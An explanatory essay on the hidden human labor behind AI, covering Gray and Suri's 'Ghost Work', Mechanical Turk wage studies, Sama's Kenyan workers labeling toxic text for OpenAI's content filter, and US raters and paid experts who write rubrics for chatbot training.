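# Ghost work: the hidden human labor behind AI

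## What ghost work means and what Gray and Suri found

Ghost work is paid human labor hidden behind services that look automated. The anthropologist Mary L. Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri introduced the term in *Ghost Work* (2019), a book about the people who label pictures, check search results, review flagged posts and answer questions that software cannot. Most of them work from home, through websites that hand out small tasks and pay for each one. The best-known site is Amazon Mechanical Turk, where "requesters" post tasks and workers claim them.

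### The definition

Gray and Suri start from on-demand work, which software assigns, checks and pays for task by task. They call it "neither inherently good nor bad". In the *Ghost Work Reader's Guide*, a companion to the book, they define ghost work as labor conditions that "fail to see or intentionally devalue" what people contribute. On-demand work becomes ghost work under those conditions, so the same captioning task could be ghost work on one platform and a decent job on another.

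Some people use "ghost work" more loosely, for anything a person does while the customer believes a machine is doing it. The two meanings overlap a lot, but work on Mechanical Turk is ghost work in Gray and Suri's sense and arguably not in the looser one. Requesters there know that people do the tasks, but they see a string of letters and digits instead of a worker's name. When Gray asked people who hired this way what they knew about their workers, one answered, "Why would I want to know that!?" The looser meaning also leaves out pay and the chance to appeal a decision, which take up much of the book.

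Gray and Suri don't always keep to their own definition. They write of "ghost work platforms" and of people who enjoy doing ghost work, which makes it sound like a kind of task again, and their examples include meal delivery and web design. Matt Bodie complained in *Ghosts in the Shell* (2019), a review for the online legal journal Jotwell, that the definition at times covers all sorts of platform workers, while the core of the term is the unseen people who supply human judgment inside an AI system.

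Much of those people's work is data labeling, which means attaching a judgment to an example so that a model can learn from it. To recognize a camelback couch, a search engine needs at least a few hundred pictures of curve-backed couches that people have labeled "camelback couch". Justin, a stay-at-home father who did this labeling, had to look the term up first. Content filters, which are separate models that detect harmful text or images, learn from examples that people have labeled as harmful or harmless. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became standard for chatbots after the book appeared, people rate or compare a model's answers, and developers train the model toward the ones people prefer.

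### An Uber ride in Chicago

Businesses usually reach such workers through an application programming interface, or API, the set of commands that one program accepts from another. A machine normally carries out those commands, but Amazon's API for Mechanical Turk let programmers write code that sends a question to a person, collects the answer and pays for it, with no manager involved.

Gray and Suri use an Uber ride to show how this works. A woman they call Emily orders a car in Chicago. Her driver, Sam, shaved off his beard the night before. Uber checks drivers' identities with selfies, a system it introduced in 2016, and Sam's selfie that morning doesn't match the bearded photo on file. Without Sam knowing, the software flags his account, and he can't pick Emily up unless someone clears it.

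The two photos go to CrowdFlower, a company that sells access to a crowd of online workers through its API. In Hyderabad, India, a woman called Ayesha claims the task at her kitchen table. She sees two thumbnails and a timer, and she earns nothing if the timer runs out before she answers. She decides that the eyes and dimples match and clicks "okay", and the system clears Sam just as he reaches the curb. Uber also pays someone else, through CrowdFlower's API, to review Ayesha's work. She is paid within minutes if her answer passes. Otherwise, she has worked for free and has no meaningful way to complain.

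Gray and Suri partly imagined this scene. They invented Emily and Sam, and they admit that they never watched Ayesha do this task, but based her part on time spent with her and workers like her. They report that real checks of this kind happen in one of every 100 Uber pickups in the United States, or roughly 13,000 a day.

### Automation's last mile

Gray and Suri think better face recognition would put Ayesha out of work, but that she would then be needed for something else. They call this the paradox of automation's last mile. The "last mile" is the part of a job that software can't yet handle and people still have to do.

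1. Most real-world tasks are open-ended. The board game go has fixed rules and a clear winner, which is why DeepMind's AlphaGo could beat the world champion in 2017. Spotting hate speech or correcting a tax return has neither, and slang, storms and new laws keep changing the right answer.
2. A system at work in the world therefore keeps meeting cases that its training data did not cover. A business whose customers expect a reply in seconds needs a person immediately, and an API can find one.
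3. The person's answers become training data. The system improves, and that particular task dries up.
4. People then want something harder from the improved system, and the harder job produces failures of its own.

Gray and Suri predict that temporary markets for human work will keep opening and closing as AI advances, and that this cycle may never end.

Some historical examples support this. In the 1800s, the textile mills of Lowell, Massachusetts, paid farm families to hand-make the shirt pieces that were too delicate for the factory floor. Social media companies needed large numbers of content moderators only after the web went mainstream, and no one planning to automate office work would have listed that job beforehand.

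The fourth step is the most doubtful. A new demand creates new human work only if people can still do the new task better or more cheaply than the machine, and Gray and Suri more or less assume that they can. They also waver on how much they are claiming. In one place they say the desire to eliminate human labor "always" generates new tasks for humans; in another, they say nobody can be sure that the last mile will ever end. The second claim is much easier to accept. We can't infer from either claim how many people the leftover work will employ, or at what pay. The prediction would hold whether the work employed ten thousand specialists or ten million people doing simple click work, which matters when judging it against the raters and paid experts who train chatbots now.

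### The study and what it found

The book draws on five years of research that began in 2013. Gray, Suri and their team interviewed more than 200 people, visited workers at home in the United States and India, collected tens of thousands of survey responses, and ran dozens of behavioral experiments and network analyses. They studied four platforms: Mechanical Turk, an open marketplace; the Universal Human Relevance System (UHRS), a similar platform Microsoft built for its own use; LeadGenius, a startup whose workers research sales leads; and Amara, a nonprofit site for captions and translations. The four are not a random sample, because Gray and Suri chose the last two partly to show how a company can design better working conditions.

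Gray and Suri were both senior researchers at Microsoft studying their own employer's platform, UHRS, so the passages on it are worth reading with some care. They don't obviously go easy on the company, though. The book retells the story of Microsoft's "permatemps", long-serving temporary staff who sued for the benefits of permanent employees. Roughly 8,000 of them shared a $97 million settlement in 2000.

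The book's best-known case on pay is Joan, who lives in Houston with her 81-year-old mother and labels pictures that social media users have flagged as offensive. After years of practice, she can earn about $40 in an average ten-hour day, or about $4 an hour.

According to the reader's guide, only 4 percent of Mechanical Turk workers earn more than $7.25 an hour, the US federal minimum wage. The guide cites no study, but the figure very probably comes from *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Hara, Adams and colleagues, 2017), which has a matching result. The study used a browser plugin that recorded when workers accepted and submitted each task. Between September 2014 and January 2017, it logged 3.8 million tasks by 2,676 people. The median worker earned about $2 an hour, and 111 workers, or 4.2 percent, averaged more than $7.25.

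Gray and Suri describe that 4 percent as "skilled, practiced, and lucky enough" to earn so much. The data support luck more than practice as an explanation. Half of the 111 workers had completed 12 tasks or fewer in the log, and Hara and colleagues warn that experience on the platform cannot explain most of the high wages. The average requester paid $11.58 an hour, but a small number of low-paying requesters posted a huge share of the tasks.

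Unpaid time also lowers the wage. Workers earn nothing while they search for tasks or for tasks they accept and then return, perhaps because the instructions make no sense or the page is broken. Returned tasks took up 45,778 of the 143,981 hours in the log, almost a third. Some of that is probably idle time. The median returned task lasted 28 seconds while the mean was over six minutes, as one would expect if people sometimes leave a task open and forget it. But *Invisible Labor in Open Source Software Ecosystems* (2024) cites a similar result from a later plugin study by Toxtli and colleagues, who found that Mechanical Turk workers spend nearly a third of their time on invisible tasks.

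Moss, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2023) challenged this picture in *Is it ethical to use Mechanical Turk for behavioral research?*, objecting that most of the evidence came from interviews, anecdotes and self-selected participants. Their two surveys covered 4,094 American workers on the platform, chosen at random from groups with different levels of experience. The respondents' finances resembled those of the general population, and most did not find the work stressful or the requesters abusive. They said it was possible to earn more than $10 an hour, and that they would not give up the flexibility for less than $25 an hour.

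The paper's researchers all disclose ties to CloudResearch, a company that helps clients run studies on Mechanical Turk. They asked what a person *can* earn and concede that this wording may raise the answers, but they checked the replies against wage estimates from actual platform activity. Their sampling is still better than anything before it, and the results deserve serious consideration.

Part of the conflict may come from which workers are counted. Moss and colleagues report that 35 percent of American workers on the platform had completed fewer than 100 tasks in total, and only about 11 percent had completed more than 5,000. Gray and Suri found a similar skew on the platforms they studied. They divide workers into "experimentalists", who try a few tasks and leave, "regulars", who put in some hours when they can, and an "always-on" core of roughly 20 percent who do about 80 percent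 of the work. A survey that gives every account holder equal weight therefore mostly describes casual users, whereas Joan belongs to the core. Both accounts could be accurate about the people they describe, though this would not explain the whole gap between $2 and $10.

Gray and Suri report that 30 percent of people doing ghost work had gone unpaid for a job at least once. This figure comes from a 2016 Pew Research Center survey on which both of them advised. *Gig Work, Online Selling and Home Sharing* (Smith, 2016), which published the results, puts the share at 29 percent of 298 gig workers, with a margin of error of plus or minus 9.2 points. Those workers included ride-hailing drivers and house cleaners, so the figure is weak evidence about people who label data. In the Mechanical Turk log, requesters rejected only 0.6 percent of the tasks whose outcome Hara and colleagues could see.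 The two numbers are compatible, since someone who does thousands of tasks will probably have one rejected eventually. A rejection also lowers a worker's approval rate, and workers with poor rates lose access to other tasks.

Money was the main reason for doing ghost work for between 46 and 71 percent of workers, depending on the platform. The rest mostly named new skills, experience, the use of free time or being their own boss. Workers with other sources of income were less likely to put money first. Kumuda, a mother of two in Chennai from a lower Hindu caste, earned about $350 a month, mostly on Mechanical Turk, which made her the highest earner in her town. Lakshya, an engineer in Delhi who was paralyzed from the waist down in an accident, turned to UHRS after a year of rejections from employers. The anonymity that hides workers also protected both of them, because a requester who sees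 only an ID number can't easily discriminate. Justin, the father who labeled couches, quit Mechanical Turk within a month and called it exploitative. Gray and Suri think people put up with the drawbacks more because the alternatives are bad, such as shop and fast-food jobs with unpredictable shifts, than because of the merits of ghost work. That seems right for Joan, but it fits less well for the Indian workers who lived in comfortable households.

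One of the biggest surprises for Gray and Suri was how much these workers rely on one another, even though platform designers treat them as separate and interchangeable. Workers swap tips about good requesters, explain difficult tasks to one another and help each other stay awake while they wait for new work. About a quarter of Mechanical Turk workers had come to the site through a friend. Kala, an electrical engineering graduate in Bangalore who worked on UHRS through an outsourcing firm, would ask her teenage sons whether an English phrase was obscene. The API doesn't record any of this help, and the businesses that profit from it don't pay for it.

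### The 20 million

The most widely repeated figure is around 20 million, which Gray and Suri give as the Pew Research Center's best estimate of the number of people involved in ghost work. But Pew was measuring online gig work in general. It asked American adults whether they had earned money in the past year through any website or app that connects workers with customers, requires a profile and handles the payment. Eight percent said yes, which comes to about 20 million people. Those who said yes included drivers, cleaners, grocery shoppers and at least one parking lot attendant.

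The Chicago ride shows the problem with the 20 million figure. The figure would include Sam, whom Emily can see, but not Ayesha, the only ghost worker in the story, because she lives in India.

Counting only online tasks lowers the figure to 5 percent of American adults, or about 12 million people. Even that is too broad, because Smith includes everything from IT work to filling in surveys and counts anyone who did a single paid task in a year. He also cites a JPMorgan Chase analysis of its own checking account customers, which found that about 1 percent earned money from an online platform in a given month.

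Gray and Suri must have understood the question, because Pew adapted its definition of gig work from a framework they had helped write. They first report the figure accurately, as 20 million US adults who earned money from tasks distributed on demand. Some pages later, they call the same people ghost workers. Others repeated the second version. A photo caption in Jacobin's *The Ghost Workers in the Machine* (2021) credits Pew with finding 20 million American adults in ghost work. A description of the book on a Social Science Research Council site has 8 percent of Americans working in a "ghost economy". A Kirkus Reviews blurb on the book's website places the 20 million around the world. The book gives no figure for the hidden workers behind AI alone, and Gray and Suri acknowledge that no other tally supports the one they use.

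### Remedies

Gray and Suri want platforms to let workers talk to each other, team up on tasks and take their ratings with them when they move to another site. One platform, LeadGenius, had already set a minimum wage and fixed hours, and gave new workers mentors. Gray and Suri also want companies that buy the labor to follow a common "good work code" and tell customers when a service relies on human workers. Disclosure alone would not raise anyone's pay, as later critics of the AI companies stress, but Gray and Suri also call for penalties for businesses that misclassify workers or fail to pay them. They want a safety net that doesn't depend on a full-time job, provided through public benefits or a basic income. They suggest that unions or similar bodies could match workers with jobs and settle disputes over pay.

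The book's most ambitious proposal is a new legal definition of employment, but it gives little detail. Writing in Jotwell, Bodie found the book vague about what the new category would contain, beyond the point that it should not center on full-time work, and called the superficiality frustrating. He suggested that the Fair Labor Standards Act, an existing American law under which to employ someone is to "suffer or permit" them to work, would be a better starting point.

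## The Kenyan workers who labeled text for OpenAI

From November 2021, OpenAI sent tens of thousands of passages to Sama, an outsourcing firm whose employees in Nairobi read and labeled them. Some described child sexual abuse, torture or suicide in graphic detail. OpenAI wanted the labels for a content filter, which it later built into ChatGPT. The public learned of the arrangement on January 18, 2023, when the TIME journalist Billy Perrigo published *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*.

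Perrigo interviewed four of the roughly three dozen workers, all of whom spoke anonymously, and reviewed hundreds of pages of internal documents from OpenAI and Sama, including payslips. The documents support the figures on pay and contracts, while the accounts of psychological harm come from the four interviews. OpenAI confirmed that Sama's Kenyan staff had worked on the filter.

These jobs differed from work on Mechanical Turk. Sama's labelers worked nine-hour shifts for a monthly salary and had managers they could complain to. If this was ghost work, it was because the public couldn't see the workers. OpenAI does not disclose which outsourcing firms it uses, and ChatGPT users had no way of knowing that people in Nairobi had read some of the worst text on the internet to make the product presentable.

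### What the workers said and how the companies replied

OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama in late 2021, worth about $200,000 in total. Sama split the workers into three teams, which handled sexual abuse, hate speech and violence.

Three workers told Perrigo that Sama expected them to label between 150 and 250 passages per shift. Sama put the number at 70. The passages ran from about 100 words to well over 1,000. A worker would have about two minutes for each passage at 250 per shift and almost eight at 70. OpenAI said it had set no productivity targets.

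OpenAI said the contracts came to about $150,000, which allows a rough check. At the agreed rate of $12.50 an hour, that pays for 12,000 hours, or about 1,330 shifts. The teams would have labeled about 93,000 passages at 70 a shift, or 200,000 at 150. "Tens of thousands" fits Sama's figure of 70 better, but this is weak evidence because several people may have labeled the same passage and senior staff rechecked some of the work.

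All four workers said the job had scarred them mentally. One described recurring visions after reading about an act of bestiality committed in front of a child, and called the experience torture. Sama offered sessions with counselors, but all four said they were unhelpful, and rare because of the pressure to be productive. Two said they could only attend group sessions, and one said managers had repeatedly refused requests for individual ones. Sama called the claim about group sessions incorrect and said licensed therapists were available to everyone at any time, individually or in groups.

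Four interviews aren't enough to establish how common the harm was, though it would be surprising if there were none. Sama paid a monthly bonus because the material was explicit, so it evidently recognized that the work was unpleasant.

OpenAI said that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care. It said it had understood that workers could get one-to-one counseling and refuse any task without penalty, and that their exposure would be limited. OpenAI researchers Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) made similar assurances in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, a paper on the company's filter. They wrote that counselors vetted all annotators before they opted in, and that annotators could opt out at any point. Neither OpenAI's statement nor the paper mentions any check on whether the vendors kept these promises.

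### Where the $12.50 went

Junior labelers, who made up most of the teams, earned a basic salary of 21,000 Kenyan shillings (about $170) a month. They also got about $70 a month for handling explicit content, plus commission for speed and accuracy. The table compares the resulting hourly pay with the rate OpenAI agreed to pay Sama.

| | Per hour | Share of $12.50 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's payment to Sama | $12.50 | 100% |
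| Junior labeler, after tax (Perrigo) | $1.32 to $1.44 | 11 to 12% |
| Quality analyst, after tax (Perrigo) | up to $2.00 | up to 16% |
| All roles, after tax (Sama) | $1.46 to $3.74 | 12 to 30% |
| Minimum wage for a Nairobi receptionist | $1.52 | 12% |

Sama would not tell Perrigo which jobs paid near the top of its range.

The other 84 to 89 percent was not all profit for Sama, which said that the $12.50 covered all its costs, including infrastructure and the salaries and benefits of the labelers, their quality analysts and their team leaders. The remainder also includes taxes, because the workers' figures are take-home pay.

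We also don't know whose hours Sama billed. At $12.50 an hour, $200,000 covers at most 16,000 hours. Three dozen people working nine-hour shifts five days a week would work that many hours in about ten weeks, but the labeling ran from November to March. Perhaps many of them worked on the project only part of the time. Or perhaps Sama billed only for labelers, so each billed hour also paid for part of a supervisor's time. The share that went to all labor could be well above 16 percent, and Sama's margin could be large, small or negative.

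A raise would have cost little. Doubling a junior labeler's take-home pay would have added $1.32 an hour to the bill before tax, or about $21,000 over all 16,000 hours. OpenAI was reportedly discussing a valuation of $29 billion when the story appeared. It could have afforded the raise, so the low wages reflect what workers in Nairobi would accept rather than what OpenAI could pay.

### Why the work ended early

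Sama canceled the contracts in February 2022, eight months early, and delivered its last labels in March. The two companies agree on these facts, but explanations for the decision differ.

In a separate pilot project, Sama collected sexual and violent images for OpenAI. It delivered a sample of 1,400 images in February for $787.50. According to a billing document, some carried OpenAI's internal code for child sexual abuse. Sama said that OpenAI added instructions about illegal categories only after the work began. As soon as its East Africa team objected, Sama said, it ended the pilot and gave notice on its other work for OpenAI. OpenAI blamed a miscommunication and said it had never wanted images of child sexual abuse. It said it had not opened the files, so it could not confirm what they contained.

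The workers' managers gave them a different reason, bad press. On February 14, TIME published an investigation into Sama's work for Facebook, in which moderators in Nairobi earned as little as $1.50 an hour watching videos of executions and child abuse. Three days later, Sama's chief executive told senior staff that the company would be "winding down the OpenAI work". Given the timing, the bad press very likely played a part, though the image pilot would have been reason enough on its own.

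Most of the labelers moved to other projects at Sama without the $70 bonus, and the rest lost their jobs. One worker recalled that when managers said they wanted to protect staff from such content, the staff answered that the work was how they fed their families. So the workers objected both to the conditions and to losing the job.

### The filter and the chatbot's training

The Kenyan workers labeled examples for a model separate from ChatGPT. A common mistake is to say that they trained ChatGPT itself through RLHF, by rating its answers. Two papers OpenAI published in 2022 show how different the two jobs were.

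In the filter Markov and colleagues describe, an annotator reads a passage and assigns it to categories such as hate, violence, self-harm or sexual content involving minors. A small model trained on many such labels can then score new text on eight categories, but it cannot write text itself. OpenAI can run it over a chatbot's output to catch harmful replies, or over training data to remove harmful passages before a chatbot learns from them. OpenAI told Perrigo that Sama's labels had served both purposes.

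Random sampling is an inefficient way to find harmful text, because only 3.4 percent of randomly chosen samples from OpenAI's customer traffic deserved any harmful label. The researchers therefore used the current version of the filter to pick out passages it scored as probably harmful or uncertain. About 40 percent of these passages deserved a harmful label, so annotators saw disturbing material more than ten times as often as they would have with random sampling. For the rarest categories, the researchers also used the language model GPT-3 to write new examples, which annotators then labeled. The dates and categories fit Sama's work, but the paper thanks unnamed "data workers" and identifies no vendor, so it doesn't prove that Sama's passages went through this exact process.

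The human ratings came from other people. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, explain how OpenAI made InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a data labeling company. The contractors did two main jobs:

1. They wrote good answers to some of about 13,000 training prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate such answers.
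2. For a larger set of about 33,000 prompts, they ranked between four and nine of the model's answers from best to worst. Nine ranked answers yield 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser.

A second model learned from these pairs to give each answer a score, called a reward. If two answers have rewards *a* and *b*, the estimated probability that a person prefers the first is 1/(1 + e^(*b* − *a*)). Equal rewards give a probability of 50 percent, and a two-point lead for the first answer gives about 88 percent. OpenAI then trained the chatbot to produce answers with high rewards.

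Nineteen of the contractors answered an anonymous survey. The largest groups were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22 percent each, followed by Americans at 17 percent. None of the listed nationalities was Kenyan. Seventeen agreed that their pay was fair, and all 19 were glad to have done the work. OpenAI ran the survey itself and about half the team did not answer, so the results are probably somewhat biased in the company's favor.

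These contractors also saw some toxic text, and Ouyang and colleagues chose them partly for their skill at spotting it. But most of their prompts were ordinary requests, such as writing a story or brainstorming ideas. They could ask OpenAI's researchers questions in a shared chat room. In March 2022, a labeler at Sama asked the researchers whether a rape scene with ambiguous consent counted as sexual violence, and the document Perrigo saw contains no reply.

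The InstructGPT paper doesn't cover ChatGPT's own training, so we can't use it to rule out that some Kenyan raters worked on ChatGPT later. But nothing in Perrigo's report suggests that Sama's teams did. The harm in Nairobi came mainly from reading graphic text all day, which building a filter requires and most preference rating does not. We therefore can't infer from the Sama case that chatbot raters in general suffer this way, and the positive survey results don't excuse conditions at Sama.

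### The case for Sama's jobs

The best evidence in Sama's favor is a randomized trial. Atkin, Schoar and Wahnschafft (2021), in *Evaluating Sama's Training and Job Programs in Nairobi, Kenya*, followed 1,115 young people who had applied for Sama's free ten-day course in digital skills. The applicants were 24 on average, and about 60 percent of them were unemployed. The researchers, all at MIT, divided them at random:

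- 281 people got neither the course nor a job referral.
- 286 people got the course but could not apply for a job at Sama.
- 548 people got the course and a referral to Sama, where they still had to pass the usual interviews.

About two and a half years later, those with both the course and the referral earned 37 percent more than the first group, whose average was 13,440 shillings a month. The earnings gain was 60 percent for women and 26 percent for men. Those with both also had an unemployment rate 10 percentage points lower. The course alone raised neither earnings nor employment, according to *The Impact of Tech-Training and Job Referrals for Youth in Kenya*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that specializes in such trials.

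Because chance decided who got a referral, we can be fairly confident that Sama's jobs caused the gain. The 37 percent is an average over everyone with a referral, and only about half of them ever worked at Sama, so the effect on those who did was probably about twice as large. But people with referrals also worked 22 percent more hours per week, so their hourly earnings rose much less than their monthly income.

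Atkin and colleagues call Sama's pay generous, at $301 a month plus benefits, about 2.5 times the formal minimum wage. Perrigo makes similar pay look meager by comparing it with the minimum wage for a receptionist. The two accounts disagree less than they seem to. Spread over 22 nine-hour shifts, $301 comes to $1.52 an hour, exactly the receptionist's minimum. Kenya has no universal minimum wage, so the MIT researchers presumably used the rate for a lower-paid occupation. Sama's jobs were good compared with what most applicants could otherwise get, but unremarkable for office work in Nairobi.

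The trial doesn't show whether reading graphic text harmed the OpenAI teams. Its final survey ended in 2020, more than a year before their project began, and the paper lists the tasks as image tagging, image annotation, data classification and dataset creation. Sama had moderated Facebook posts in Nairobi since 2019, so some participants may have seen disturbing content, but the paper doesn't report on them separately.

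People with referrals did report higher life satisfaction, by about half a point on a scale from 0 to 10. That counts against the idea that Sama's work was miserable in general. But nobody asked about intrusive images or other symptoms of trauma, and an average over hundreds of people could easily hide serious harm to a few dozen. The trial also compares having a job at Sama with not having one. Measuring the harm from the content would require comparing Sama employees who labeled graphic text with those who labeled other material, such as street scenes.

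The trial is strong evidence against the claim that outsourced data work leaves Kenyans worse off, but it does little to answer the complaint that Sama and OpenAI exposed people to traumatic text without enough support. Sama could have provided better counseling and lowered the quota without abolishing the jobs.

### Lawsuits, layoffs and liquidation

Kenya's best-known lawsuits over Sama concern Facebook moderation, not the OpenAI project. Nothias, in *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*, counted three ongoing cases against Meta, Facebook's owner, in March 2026. Daniel Motaung, a South African who moderated posts at Sama, brought the first. According to Vota (2026), in *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit*, Motaung had led an attempt to form a union in 2019, and Sama wrote in his dismissal letter that this had put its relationship with Facebook at great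 risk. Sama says it fired him for bullying and coercing colleagues.

In another case, brought by 184 former moderators, the court postponed its ruling again in February 2026, Tech-ish reported. According to HapaKenya (2026), the moderators' cases include allegations of human trafficking and unfair dismissal, and the petitioners want more than $1.6 billion in compensation. The allegations remain unproven years after the first filing.

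In July 2023, several people who had worked on the OpenAI project petitioned Kenya's National Assembly to investigate conditions at outsourcing firms. Kenyan workers have since formed the Data Labelers Association, which campaigns for people who label data for any client. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre describes another petition, in which 35 tech workers, including content moderators and ride-hailing workers, opposed a bill. They said Meta and Sama had lobbied for the bill to protect themselves from lawsuits.

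Sama gave up content moderation in 2023 but kept labeling data for Meta. In April 2026, Meta ended that contract, and Sama sent redundancy notices to 1,108 employees in Nairobi, as Capital FM reported in *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). Sama said that client programs in its industry naturally change. HapaKenya reports speculation that the contract's end was connected to Meta's camera-equipped Ray-Ban glasses, because Kenya's data protection regulator had confirmed two weeks earlier that it was investigating privacy violations involving them.

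On November 9, Perrigo reported in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (2026) that Sama was closing and liquidating its assets, according to a letter to its creditors. Seven months earlier, Sama had lost a contract that supported a large part of its Nairobi operations. The lawsuits may well have scared off clients and lenders too, but a failing company has an obvious motive to blame the people suing it. The headline's mention of OpenAI could mislead readers, since the major lawsuits are about work for Meta.

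The collapse weakens the economic case for Sama's jobs but doesn't refute the trial. Atkin and colleagues found that people who had left Sama still earned more than the comparison group, which suggests that the experience was useful elsewhere. But Vota points out that those people left one at a time, while Sama was hiring for a big contract. Nobody has measured what happens when more than a thousand people with the same skills look for work in the same city at once.

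It also leaves former workers with one less company to hold responsible. Ngugi (2026) reported in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* that the Oversight Lab, an African technology watchdog, is calling for compensation, investigations and tighter rules for outsourcing. The group argues that the current system leaves workers to pursue a contractor while the company that benefited from their work stays out of reach. If Sama's assets run out, the moderators' compensation will depend largely on whether Kenyan courts hold Meta liable for people it never formally employed.

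## American raters and paid experts who train today's chatbots

AI developers also use thousands of people in the United States, usually through contractors, to rate and correct chatbots' answers. In September 2025, the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA, 2025), which organizes workers at Google's parent company and its suppliers, and the advocacy group TechEquity released *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on these raters' working conditions. The title applies Gray and Suri's word "ghost" to people who mostly have American employers and a regular hourly wage.

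### The union's survey

The union and TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. The median wage was $15 an hour, and the median week had 29 paid hours. At that wage and those hours, a worker would earn $22,620 over 52 weeks, not counting income from elsewhere. More than half of the respondents had at least one other job.

Unpaid waiting lowers workers' effective hourly wage. Sixty-six percent of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, 26 percent spent more than eight, and only 30 percent said they earned anything for that time. Adding three unpaid hours to 29 paid ones would cut a wage of $15 an hour to about $13.60, and adding eight would cut it to about $11.75. The loss is smaller than on Mechanical Turk, where returned tasks alone took up almost a third of the logged hours.

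AWU-CWA and TechEquity report that 87 percent of respondents regularly got tasks for which they had no adequate training. This headline figure seems to include everyone who didn't answer "never", even the 37 percent who said it happened "sometimes", meaning at least once a month. Twenty percent said several times a day and 26 percent several times a week, so 46 percent would be a fairer figure for "regularly".

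The union tested the questionnaire on its own members, then posted it on social media and circulated it through workers' networks. People with a grievance were probably more likely to see it and answer it, and the union was campaigning for better pay at GlobalLogic, one of the main employers in the sample. The survey is good evidence that unpaid waiting, unexplained suspensions and rushed tasks occur at American contractors. It can't be used to estimate what share of American data workers face them, so the report's conclusion that poor conditions are "widespread" is too strong. The report also describes a "race to the bottom", but the only pay trend it gives is a rise for Google's search raters, who earned as little as $10 an hour before a union campaign in 2023 and $14 right after it.

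The $15 median, at least, seems plausible. Futurism's *AI Grunt Work* puts GlobalLogic's wages at $16 to $21 an hour, and workers at Telus, another large contractor, told the union they earned $12 to $14. Many respondents wanted to keep their jobs if conditions improved. A third had a disability, and some said they could not manage a job outside the home.

### Google's contracted raters

Casilli, in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, reproduces a GlobalLogic worker's description of the job. She sees a prompt and two answers, chooses the answer that better fits the guidelines, and marks any violations. Occasionally, she has to try to stump the model. OpenAI's contractors did similar work for InstructGPT in 2022. Other Google raters also describe strict time limits. One rater at Telus told the union that if a video took ten minutes to review but was estimated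 at five, he was paid for five.

In 2023, Google began building a team of "super raters", many of them teachers, writers and people with advanced degrees. More than 200 contractors who worked on Google's AI products lost their jobs without warning in August 2025, according to Goreja's summary of a WIRED report. Most of them worked for GlobalLogic. IANS's *Google lays off over 200 AI contractors* reports that Andrew Lauzon, a super rater, asked for a reason and was told only that there was a "ramp-down on the project". Some workers fear that they trained their own replacements, but the project may simply have ended, and neither Google nor GlobalLogic has said anything that settles the question.

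Google disputes how much raters shape its models. According to Futurism, a spokesperson said that quality raters' feedback helps measure how well the systems work but does "not directly impact our algorithms or models". That may be true of people who only score finished products, but it is less likely to be true of raters who rewrite a chatbot's answers. Even scores affect the product if engineers use them to choose between two versions.

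### From raters to specialists

Chatbots trained on ratings like these became good at sounding clever but remained too unreliable for much professional work. Programming was the exception, because software can check whether code runs and gives the right output. No such test existed for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so AI companies began paying professionals to write tests for this kind of work. The journalist Josh Dzieza describes this shift in a feature that 凤凰网 published in Chinese as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them").

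The specialists write problems that current models get wrong, judge long answers, and write rubrics, which are detailed lists of what a good answer must contain. OpenAI's *HealthBench* (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a test of medical advice, shows how rubrics work. OpenAI worked with 262 physicians to assemble 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria for judging the replies, or about ten per conversation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. A model checks which criteria the reply meets, and the score is the total divided by the highest possible total. A reply that earns 12 of 20 possible points but loses 4 for a dangerous suggestion scores 8/20, or 40 percent. A developer can also use a rubric score as the reward in training.

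Firms such as Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Turing find the specialists. Bloomberg's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) lists bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors among the recruits. Three 19-year-olds founded Mercor in 2023 as a hiring platform. It reached a valuation of $10 billion in 2025 and says about 30,000 professionals work through it every week.

Advertised pay varies a lot. In October 2025, Scale AI's subsidiary Outlier listed expert work at $30 to $50 an hour, according to an AFP report in Dawn, *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025). Malone (2026), in *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs*, gives $100 an hour or more for specialized professionals, and Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) mentions rates of $150 or more. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports the highest rate,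 $400 an hour, which recruiters advertised for attorneys. These offers are for different professions at different firms, so they don't show that pay is rising. Hourly rates also don't show how much workers earn in total unless we know how many hours the work lasts.

Katya, one of the workers in Dzieza's feature, had worked in content marketing until AI took over much of the field. An advertisement for copywriters at $45 an hour and up led her to Mercor's website, but it looked suspicious and she closed the page. A few weeks later, still out of work, she got a message inviting her to apply, and she did. After an interview with an AI called Melvin, she joined several hundred people who were writing questions that users might ask a chatbot, ideal answers to them, and rubrics. Each task took hours. She liked the work and the pay, and was saving for the first and last months' rent on an apartment.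 After two days the project paused, and a few days later a supervisor announced its cancellation.

### Which features of ghost work persist

The API hid Mechanical Turk workers from the people who hired them, whereas Mercor mostly hides the client from the workers. The company had Katya's résumé, interviewed her on camera, checked her background and had her install monitoring software on her laptop. But nobody told her whose AI she was training, and managers referred only to "the client". Secrecy agreements can also make it hard to find the next job. A worker for the contractor Digitive told the union that the agreements hurt résumés because people can't describe what they did.

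Many of these workers are independent contractors, so federal law does not entitle them to a minimum wage or overtime. In the union's survey, contractors earned a median of $20.50 an hour, compared with $14.60 for part-time employees, though only 21 contractors reported a wage. Fifty-six percent of contractors went unpaid for training, compared with 10 percent of full-time employees.

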